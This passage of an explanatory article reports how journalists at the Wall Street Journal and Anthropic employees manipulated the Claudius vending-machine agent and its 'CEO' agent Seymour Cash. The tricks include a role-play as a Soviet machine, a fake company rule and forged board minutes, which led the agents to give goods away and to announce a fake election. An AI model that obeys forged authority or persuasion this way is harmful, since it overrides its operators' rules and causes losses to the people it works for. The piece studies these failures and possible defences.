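These figures are weak evidence that the shop had become harder to exploit. Anthropic had improved the agents' instructions, but its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Discounts would have fallen because fewer people were asking for them, even if the agent was just as easy to persuade. Some employees had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. One employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted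 for one name for the new chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected to the job, and the project's supervisors had to step in.

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions in their newsroom. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, describes the three-week trial in an article that the Greek newspaper *To Vima* republished. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with no locks or sensors, so Claudius relied on people to tell it what was in stock.

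The first version of Claudius used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists gained access. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It responded by announcing a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another journalist, Rob Barry, then cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

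Claudius also agreed to order several bottles of wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5, then gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, though the journalists later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic introduced the second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as chief executive. For a while, Claudius rejected price cuts and special orders. Long then produced a fake company document and fake board minutes. According to these, the board had suspended the chief executive's authority to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which accepted the decision after some discussion, and everything became free again.

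These tricks resemble the forged notices that Wang, Politi and colleagues' automated search produced, but people came up with them without such a search. Stern's account doesn't say how many other attempts failed. Anthropic wanted the journalists to find faults, and they had little to lose by trying, so an ordinary shop would probably face fewer attempts, though some would come from people who wanted to make money.

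Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as it filled its *context window*, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. In the first phase, Anthropic had given Claudius a way to keep notes because the shop's full history would not fit. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's customers use.

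In its own report, Anthropic attributes many of the problems to training that makes models eager to help, so they do business like a friend who wants to be nice. All of these explanations could be partly right. Showing the fake minutes to a newly started agent with an almost empty context window could help separate them.

Graham told Stern that everything that broke was something to fix. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation for the second phase, and it acknowledges that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both agents used the same model. In Anthropic's own shop, Seymour Cash had ruled out any price with a margin below 50%, but the rule held only as long as the agents enforced it. A price floor in ordinary software would have blocked the free sales whatever the journalists persuaded the agents to believe.
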